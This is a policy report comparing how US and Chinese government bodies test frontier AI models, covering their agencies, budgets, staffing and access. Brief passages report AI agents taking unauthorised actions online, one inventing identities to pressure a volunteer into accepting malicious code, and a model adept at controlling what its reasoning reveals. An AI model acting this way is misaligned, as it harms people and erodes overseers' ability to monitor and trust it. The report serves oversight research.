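The NSA specialises in cyber, and other agencies know more about weapons of mass destruction. The Energy Department's national laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and several also study biological and chemical threats. Some tests need the laboratories' knowledge because a grader must know the right answer to judge what a model says about a nuclear device, and much of that information is classified. The US centre, whose remit is unclassified, could not do this work alone.

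The centre works with these specialists mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the centre set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The task force covers nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and cyber risks, and members were to develop tests together and share experts and facilities. In December 2024, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced that it was one of the ten laboratories.

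The task force continued after the change of administration. NIST added a note in May 2026 that TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies. That month *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the task force would evaluate leading American companies' models before deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks. This is the latest public evidence that TRAINS is active, and it predates Executive Order 14409, which does not mention the task force. The order involves other agencies only "as appropriate" and does not name the Energy Department in any testing role. A presidential memorandum of 5 June does include the department in work with industry to protect data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could extend to joint testing, but the aim is to keep models from being stolen or sabotaged, not to find out what they can do.

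### Biological risk and loss of control

The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not count as a covered frontier model. Bearman recommends adding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities to the criteria, along with the ability to speed up AI research without human help. Otherwise, he argues, the government may not anticipate these dangers.

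The US centre provides a fallback for biology. Its mandate includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it can call on the national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health through the TRAINS task force. If the task force is still active, the United States has the expertise to test for biological risk. But it has no biological equivalent of the cyber programme, with a deadline, a threshold and a named official who must decide.

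No agency has an explicit duty to test whether American models might escape human control. The June memorandum requires that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be "steerable, and controllable", so these agencies have a reason to check the models they use. Cyber tests can also reveal control problems by accident. In August Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One had invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The NSA's testers might see similar behaviour, but only if they record how a model reaches its goal as well as whether it succeeds.

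The timing of the tests is another weakness. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the IAPS commentary, points out that developers use their strongest models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The order's access period depends on a planned release to partners. A company could therefore spend months before the 30 days began using a model to automate its own AI research, where a loss of control might do great damage.

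## Which Chinese bodies could do this work, and to whom do they answer?

China has no single agency that tests frontier models for catastrophic capabilities. Its most capable testers cannot order a company to hand over a model, and the regulator that clears AI services for launch has concentrated on political content. Asia Society's mid-2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. President Trump narrowed the American gap in June by giving the NSA's director the final decision on a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. No Chinese official has publicly taken on a comparable role.

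A Chinese body's relation to the state affects who can give it orders and whether companies have to cooperate with it. Ministries, regulators and the research institutes under them are part of the state. Some laboratories depend on state funding but choose much of their own research. The authorities also tolerate a few private groups that work on AI risk. The Communist Party has some control over all of these bodies, so none of them is independent in the way an American or British nonprofit can be.

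| Body | Relation to the state | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Part of the state | Sets compulsory tests, mainly of content |
| CAICT | Part of the state, under the industry ministry | Tests models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Funded by the state | Builds models and tests models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Probably funded by the state | Appears to test models |
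| CnAISDA | Backed by the state, but not formally part of it | Represents members, some of which test models |
| Concordia AI | Tolerated by the state | Works with Shanghai AI Laboratory on frontier risks |

### How CnAISDA came about

China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) largely to get invited to an international meeting. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of the international network of government testing bodies, planned for San Francisco that November. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's mid-2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, reports that foreign contacts told China it would need its own safety institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who were already worried about AI risks began pressing the government to create one.

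In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it had in mind. Several groups then bid to become the national AI safety institute, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

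Chinese ministries were competing for control of the new body, and the San Francisco meeting took place before China had announced anything. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that China was not a founding member, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

CnAISDA first appeared in public on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name is the same as the one on Zeng's slide and ends in *wangluo*, or "network". The Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in English. Singer and his co-authors suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. "Safety" is a loose translation of *anquan*, which also means security and which Chinese officials have often used for public order.

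### Who belongs to it

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is unlike the other members. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has an arm that serves the military industry. It had previously played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

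The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where its best-known figures are also based. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's most prominent advocate, although its website does not list her. CnAISDA's access to China's leaders probably owes more to these people than to its formal status.

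### What it is for

At the Paris event Xue described CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, with the job of representing China in dealings with its counterparts. The event's hosts published an account of his remarks in the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). (The institute, which Xue heads, is part of Tsinghua.)

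The founding document covers the dangers that concern Western safety institutes. It proposes that scientists and governments agree on red lines, and that the world be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference may come from a free translation, but a threshold would commit signatories to much more than a promise to give warning would, because someone would have to measure models against it.

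Stopping the spread of dangerous models is also hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In an article about the launch, Fu conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

### How far the government stands behind it

Fu and the organisers of the Paris event both said that CnAISDA had government support. In early February 2025, DigiChina had found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's powerful economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed the government's backing. Sheehan says he and others heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part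 of the government.

The official's statement makes Sheehan's account more believable, but being under the NDRC does not by itself give CnAISDA a mandate. None of these accounts mentions an order for CnAISDA to test anything, or a rule that obliges companies or ministries to listen to it. In 2025, CnAISDA had no budget or dedicated staff of its own.

Singer and his co-authors believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but they attribute the government's support mainly to its wish to take part in international discussions. The circumstances support this reading, since the bureaucracy took up the question when an invitation was at stake and chose a form that imposed no new duties on Chinese developers. The leaders may also be genuinely concerned. The official summary of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges"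 and called for systems for technical monitoring and emergency response.

### Does it test models?

Three members of CnAISDA test models: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI. They did so before the association existed, and it does no testing itself. It gives foreign governments a single point of contact, which is useful, but a foreign official who wanted to discuss a particular test would still have to talk to the member that ran it.

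CnAISDA has also published members' work under its own name. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT convenes, published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA reissued them at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign the second version, which suggests that CnAISDA's sponsorship put little pressure on companies.

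At the same conference a year later, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended on 18 July. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and named misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

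The published account contains no test result from CnAISDA itself, and all the technical work on the programme came from its members. Seventeen months after the launch, the members were still discussing the proper role of AI safety institutions. CnAISDA said it would continue to advance research on frontier safety evaluation.

### CAICT and the industry it tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is part of the state. Its parent, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), relies on it and similar institutes for standards, testing and certification. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, CAICT has worked on AI security since at least 2018 and has run a safety benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance since April 2024. A new round of its tests started in 2026.

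The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance has close ties to the government. Four central government bodies (the NDRC, MIIT, the science ministry and the CAC) led its creation in October 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, examined a membership list from March 2020. Companies made up 511 of the 567 named members, but state-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair positions. The alliance also ran competitions whose winners received public subsidies. One medical AI company won a cash prize of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), research subsidies and an investment from a state-backed fund.

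These ties give CAICT good contacts among developers and probably make companies more willing to submit models. They also mean CAICT grades products from an industry its parent ministry exists to promote. The US centre has a similar problem inside the Commerce Department. If CAICT found that a leading Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, MIIT would have to weigh the danger against its industrial goals before anyone outside the ministry heard about it.

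### Shanghai AI Laboratory as developer and judge

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical claim to be China's frontier tester. The government backs it, but it is not a regulator or part of one. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) describes its primary aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. The lab develops the InternLM language models and the InternVL models, which also handle images. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on the lab's own models and those of other developers, and since 2025 the lab has published evaluations of frontier risks.

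In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reports from the July conference, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues for combining the two roles. He says good evaluators need to understand a model's internals, how safety training changes its abilities, and how benchmark answers leak into training data. People who build large models learn these things through their work, while outsiders who only send prompts to a finished model may not. This is a good reason to hire people who have built models, but it doesn't show that the testing body must build them too. Britain's AI Security Institute runs demanding tests without developing frontier models.

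The laboratory's researchers compare their employer's models with those of competitors, so they have an incentive to choose tests on which their own models do well. Competitors have an incentive to withhold unreleased models and technical details from a rival. A dangerous result from one of the laboratory's own models would be the most awkward case, because Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is responsible for both the model and the test. Publishing the methods helps guard against biased test selection, since others can repeat the tests, but it doesn't persuade competitors to share unreleased models.

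A law could override that reluctance, but Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. It therefore depends on other developers' voluntary cooperation for anything it cannot download or buy. Triolo also finds little public evidence that the laboratory's findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

Its partner on frontier risks, Concordia AI, has even less official standing. Concordia is a Beijing-based social enterprise that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Concordia and the laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, and they also published evaluations together. Concordia can introduce ideas and methods from abroad, but it has no power over companies and can operate only as long as the authorities allow it.

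### The Beijing institute left off the list

Zeng Yi also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which appears to evaluate Chinese models. His group has developed a benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, whose subjects include autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. Asia Society places the institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Singer and his co-authors describe it as functioning like a safety institute for the city of Beijing. DigiChina dates its launch to September 2024, while Asia Society gives February 2025. DigiChina's date is more reliable because its article appeared on 6 February 2025 and already described the launch as a past event.

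The institute is not a member of CnAISDA, despite its name and subject. Zeng appears on the association's website, and the Institute of Automation, where he is a professor, is a member. The government may have been unwilling to adopt one of the rival bids, but no public account explains the omission.

### Where the authority lies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI models. It leads the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules, and it set up the filing system and its security assessments. It is also close to the top leadership, because it serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace whose chairman, Cai Qi, is President Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the agency has focused more on political content than on pathogens.

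TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents, published the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of human control, and it introduces a way to grade risks. It is technical guidance and does not bind companies.

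TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety (WG9) and is turning the framework's list of risks into technical standards. These standards are the most plausible route to compulsory tests for catastrophic capabilities in China, because the CAC could require them without a new agency by adding them to the assessment that companies already have to pass.

Whether it wants to is less certain. Sheehan sees the CAC and its subordinate bodies widening their attention to cyberattacks, agents and psychological harm. But in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin, also of the Asia Society, that "safety" still meant security and control of information in practice, and he found little attention to weapons of mass destruction. Both accounts can be true, since a committee can write standards years before anyone enforces them.

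Other parts of the government share the field:

- MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and supplies much of the technical work behind them, chiefly through CAICT.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led China's early AI plans, and in 2021 it published ethical norms under which AI must always remain under human control. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mostly advised party leaders on science strategy, with little part in domestic AI rules.
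- The NDRC coordinates AI policy across ministries. Leaders reportedly gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared, but they never announced it, and outsiders do not know how well it works.
- The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, takes part in testing related to software vulnerabilities.

The security ministry is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the NSA in this field, and its testing is just as hard to observe. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September that the minister, Chen Yixin, had written an article calling for the rapid creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks. He warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, but also complained at length about political rumours. The article appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes, so the two agencies were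 at least willing to work together on publishing it.

These agencies do not seem to be linked to the civilian testers. The US centre can draw on nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies through the TRAINS task force. According to Asia Society, Chinese technical institutions do not appear to have built comparable relationships with cyber and biosecurity specialists, or to have a way of testing models under classified conditions. Such arrangements could exist in secret, but then even the civilian institutions that deal with foreigners might not know about them.

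### Rivalry or division of labour

The ministries have taken work from one another before. The science ministry led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT was in charge by the time the final AI regulation came out in 2025. In 2023 the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC, which took over part of the CAC's authority over data. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise. The ministries competed in the same way over a safety institute. Sheehan warns that outsiders can only make informed guesses about such turf wars.

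Forming a network let the government avoid favouring one institution over the others. All the members kept their independence and gained some prestige. Triolo sees the arrangement as more deliberate, arguing that China often governs strategic technologies through overlapping institutions. He argues that the network is developing a sensible division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for and what the standards should be.

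The division of labour he describes covers research but not decisions. Suppose Shanghai AI Laboratory found that another company's unreleased model could plan a biological attack. It could tell the company, the CAC, MIIT or the NDRC, and each would have some claim to act, but none of these accounts identifies an official who would have to. If the model was about to be released as a public service in China, the CAC would be the most likely to step in, because it already controls that process. It is less clear who would step in if the company used the model only internally.

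### Will the World AI Cooperation Organization replace CnAISDA abroad?

CnAISDA also faces competition for its international role. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang backed the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally based in Shanghai. Two months later Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. On this view, the CAC would keep control of domestic regulation, while WAICO would represent China and its allies internationally.

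On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". By early December there was no public report that the agreement had entered into force.

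WAICO outranks CnAISDA diplomatically. The foreign minister signed for China, and Xi promoted the organisation in his speech the next day. But its purpose is different. Graylin describes its programme as infrastructure and capacity-building for developing countries, and alongside the launch Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years. Neither he nor Xinhua mentions model testing among its tasks. WAICO also has no Western members, so it cannot easily stand in for a body whose main job is to talk to safety institutes such as those in London and Washington.

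The prediction had not come true by the summer of 2026. CnAISDA held its workshop two days after the signing and still described itself as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutions. WAICO could still take over some of that work if its members decide to develop common testing standards, but for now the two bodies mostly address different audiences.

Direct talks between the governments may do more to sideline CnAISDA. In September 2026 the two countries discussed AI under their existing trade consultation mechanism, according to a commerce ministry briefing covered in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Neither report mentions CnAISDA. Its experts could still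 advise the Chinese delegation, but the ministries would choose whom to send.

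## How many people and how much money do they have?

The US centre had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and probably around 30 staff. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. American security agencies keep their figures secret. Reliable counts of the people in China who test for catastrophic capabilities are hard to find.

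| Body | People | Money per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | About 30 (estimate) | About $15 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| NSA's testing programme | Secret | Secret | 2026 |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million (about $88 million) | 2026 |
| CnAISDA | No testers | No budget of its own | 2025 |
| CAICT | No reliable figure for testers | No reliable figure | – |
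| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No reliable figure for testers | No reliable figure | – |

### Where the $15 million comes from

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Transformer and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, count half the loan towards 2026, which brings the total for that year to $15 million.

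The loan period ended with the fiscal year. Unless other money has replaced the loan, the centre's annual budget has fallen by a third to roughly $10 million, the figure in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November.

Federal Budget IQ quotes the text that accompanied the appropriation, which sets aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work and up to $10 million for the centre. More than four-fifths of the $55 million therefore goes to other NIST research, much of it presumably in the Information Technology Laboratory, which NIST (2026) lists with the centre as where it does AI work. Some accounts make the centre look much richer. For example, the headline of Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts "$55 Million" next to the centre's "17 Federal Taskings".

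### Around 30 people in six teams

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all the agency's AI work in 2026, including the centre's. Two rough calculations suggest that the centre has about a third of them.

One estimate of the centre's staff is based on the size of UK AISI, which the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put at roughly 100 employees in May. Transformer reported that this is more than three times the centre's staff, so the centre would have at most 33 people. The other estimate is based on the $15 million budget. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, and adds roughly 30% for further overheads, contracts and computing. At those rates, the budget would pay for about 33 people.

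The true number could be somewhat higher, because the AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff without counting its policy and operations teams. It could also be lower by now, as the Associated Press mentioned departures from the centre in November but did not say how many.

NIST's main laboratory account fell from 2,675 posts in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, a drop of about 8%. Many of the lost posts were probably already empty, since the account paid for the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time staff in 2025. The number of AI posts, however, rose from 81 to 93. These figures don't measure how many people left the centre.

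NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams at the centre: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. If the staff were spread evenly, each team would have about five people. That is very few for the chemistry and biology team, which has to cover both general-purpose models and specialised ones that design molecules. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September.

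A team this small depends heavily on individuals. Paul Christiano, its best-known researcher, joined in 2024 to design and run tests of the most advanced models (Axios, 2024). The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House, according to Reuters, would be about a tenth of the centre's staff.

### How much bigger is the British institute?

Published comparisons of the centre's budget with Britain's differ because they include different sums. UK AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. That is 5.9 times the centre's budget with the loan and 8.8 times without it. This explains why Transformer wrote "almost six times" while the Associated Press put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The New York Times compared £360 million of British backing with $10 million for the centre,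 but the £360 million must cover several years.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This exaggerates the gap, because testing a given model costs a large government about the same as a small one. The budgets also leave out the help that both bodies get from other agencies, but the two central teams differ greatly in size on any of these measures.

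### How much time does the centre have for each model?

Dividing the centre's working time by the number of new models gives a rough idea of how thoroughly it could test them. The inputs below are assumptions.

- Technical staff: 25 of the 30, since the Institute for Progress reckons on at least six technical employees for each support worker.
- Working time: 46 weeks a year each, or 1,150 person-weeks in all.
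- Share spent testing particular models: half, or 575 person-weeks. The rest goes on building tests, writing guidelines and briefing officials.
- Major releases: 40 a year from American and Chinese developers together, for example ten developers with four releases each.

Dividing 575 person-weeks by 40 major releases gives about 14 person-weeks per model. That is between three and four people working for a month to cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The figure would be about 29 person-weeks with 20 major releases and seven with 80. On the same assumptions, UK AISI's 100 technical staff would have about 58 person-weeks per model.

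Fourteen person-weeks is enough to run existing question sets and some agent tasks and to check the results, but not enough for an uplift study. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took up to 600 forty-hour weeks of participants' time, slightly more than all the time the centre has for testing models in this example. The centre could pay outsiders to run such a trial, but the money would have to come from its budget of $10 million to $15 million.

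In practice the centre would divide its time unequally, and could spend a day on a minor update and months on a model that looked dangerous. NIST's budget submission set a target of four published reports on frontier models in 2027 without extra money, and eight with it. Four reports would allow more than 140 person-weeks each, but only if the centre ignored every other release. That would be difficult, because developers also expect it to test their models before launch. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements to do this for three more companies.

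### Pay, citizenship and clearances

Most technical posts in NIST's 2027 request carry salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000. AI companies offer far more. The New York Times reported that many of the British institute's staff had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some of them called a "tour of duty". The Institute for Progress notes that NIST has special authority to pay senior researchers above the usual federal ceiling, but using it would mean hiring fewer people from the same budget.

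The US centre also hires only American citizens, which rules out many researchers who work in the United States on visas. The UK AISI is more flexible about citizenship. Xander Davies, who leads its team that tries to break through models' safeguards, is American.

The centre's careers page does not mention security clearances, but staff would need them to work on classified tests with the national laboratories. A recruit from a technology company may wait months for approval.

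### Computing for tests

To cover computing, the Institute for Progress adds about 8% to staff and overhead costs, which comes to about $1 million a year for a $15 million centre. UK AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, though it shares those machines with other researchers.

The amount of computing may matter less than its security. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal, cites an estimate that a government cluster for checking frontier models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models. But some tests require a copy of the model's parameters, and a government that held copies of the leading American models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The proposal therefore calls for a facility cut off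 from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by other states. It warns that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are that secure. Without such a facility, the centre would have to run its most intrusive tests on the developers' own machines or skip them.

### What would a larger centre cost?

Proposals for the centre's annual budget range from $20 million to $155 million:

- $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June. Its supporters wanted more, but Transformer reported that a procedural rule kept them to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.
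- $26 million for what the Institute for Progress calls a "limited" centre, able to run basic tests for the most serious risks.
- $27 million in the White House's request for fiscal 2027.
- $84 million for the Institute for Progress's "equipped" centre, which could carry out all the tasks in the administration's AI action plan.
- $100 million in a draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to that amount each year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.
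- $67 million to $155 million in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, for 80 to 150 technical staff, with a further $155 million to $275 million in set-up costs.

Even a law authorising $100 million might leave the centre with much less, because Congress still has to appropriate the money.

The White House request is the most detailed of these plans. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) confirms the $27 million, while Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gives $28 million. The higher figure seems to include an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work.

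The request would add 34 posts, about 29 of them technical. On the assumptions above, that would raise the staff time per model from 14 person-weeks to about 31. The new posts include five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. None has a title in biology or chemistry, though the two "physical scientists" could be chemists. Less than a third of the extra $16 million in the first year would go to salaries and benefits, and the rest to contracts, equipment and other costs. About $5 million of the increase is for research and published evaluations, which are also meant to promote AI that protects free speech and American values, so not all of the increase would go to tests for catastrophic capabilities.

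This was the only programme increase in a NIST request that cut the agency's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million, largely by ending one-off projects that Congress had added. The administration evidently wanted a bigger centre, but it drew up the request before Anthropic released Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials in the spring. The Institute for Progress argues that $27 million is no longer enough.

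The think tank's own estimate of $84 million may also be too low. The think tank assumes that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move on to other work. By July, models were already becoming too capable for the standard tests of hacking ability. If the centre has to replace its hardest tasks every year, it will need those engineers permanently.

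The administration can find money for the centre without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress points out that NIST's leaders can move money between programmes, that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off needs, and that other agencies can pay the centre to test models for them. This money would probably be better suited to covering a shortfall in a single year than to supporting permanent staff.

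### The missing Chinese figures

China's CnAISDA has no testers because it runs no tests. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that it might one day create a secretariat.

CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory employ testers, but their total staff would be a poor guide to how many, because CAICT also works on telecommunications, standards and certification, and the laboratory also builds models. NIST's total is similarly misleading. Its 2026 budget includes 2,729 posts, about 90 times the estimated staff of the US centre, and only some of the centre's people test for catastrophic capabilities. Comparing CAICT's whole workforce with the US centre would repeat the mistake behind the $55 million figure on a larger scale.

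The author lists on Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports are weak evidence of its staff numbers. Concordia AI worked on some of the reports, so the lists can include people the laboratory doesn't employ. They can also include students, managers and model builders who helped for a few days, and leave out the engineers who kept the computers running. Forty names could mean 40 full-time testers, or four full-time testers and 36 colleagues whose one week each adds up to less than a year of one person's work.

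Budgets would be hard to compare even if the Chinese bodies published them. Salaries differ between the two countries, and a laboratory that trains its own models already has chips and engineers that a separate testing centre would have to pay for. Shanghai AI Laboratory could therefore run demanding tests on a small testing budget. Job advertisements for biosecurity or hacking specialists, or a budget line for frontier risk testing, would be better evidence of a permanent team than a long list of authors on a paper.

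## Which models can the testers reach, and when?

The US centre tests some of the strongest American models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. No known public record shows a Chinese state-linked body getting similar access to another developer's model for tests of catastrophic capabilities. Testers in both countries can examine Chinese open-weight models in depth, but only after release.

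### Six levels of access

Access differs in depth and in timing. The levels below run roughly from the least privileged to the most.

1. Public interface: testers use the model as ordinary customers. The developer's filters block many of the most informative requests, and the developer can close the account.
2. Downloaded weights: testers run an open-weight model on their own computers. They can train away its refusals and repeat a test as often as their computing allows.
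3. Pre-deployment interface: the developer still hosts the model but lets testers send it requests before launch.
4. Versions with safeguards removed: testers can measure what the model is able to do without refusals getting in the way.
5. Reasoning records and internal documents: testers read the working that a model writes before it answers, as well as the developer's own test results and security information.
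6. Models used only inside the developer: testers reach systems that the company's staff already use but that the public may never get.

The order is not strict. Testers can run deeper tests on downloaded weights than through a filtered interface before deployment, but they get the weights too late for a bad result to affect the release.

Removing safeguards can mean switching off only a model's filters or also removing its trained refusals. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests that the private biosecurity group ran on an OpenAI model with the biological filters switched off. Such a model may still refuse because of its training, and a tester could mistake the refusal for a lack of knowledge. A "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards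 at all, avoids this problem.

Reasoning records help testers tell whether a model failed at a task or held back. They are becoming less dependable, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning shows. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.)

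The table gives the best access that public sources document for each body, or that it could get without anyone's permission.

| Body | Closed American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | Before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed; some models that were still unreleased | Downloaded weights, after release |
| NSA | Up to 30 days of early access if the developer agrees; depth secret | Downloaded weights, after release |
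| UK AISI | Before release, with one reported exception among major models | Downloaded weights, after release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public interfaces at most | Its own models at any stage; other developers' after release |
| CAICT | Public interfaces at most | Other developers' models after release |
| CnAISDA | None, as it runs no tests | None, as it runs no tests |

### What the American agreements promise

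The US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that the centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a marked change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

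The public knows the agreements mainly through announcements. According to NIST, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do joint research with the developers. They also support testing in classified settings, which matters for nuclear and some biological questions. Experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS task force. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

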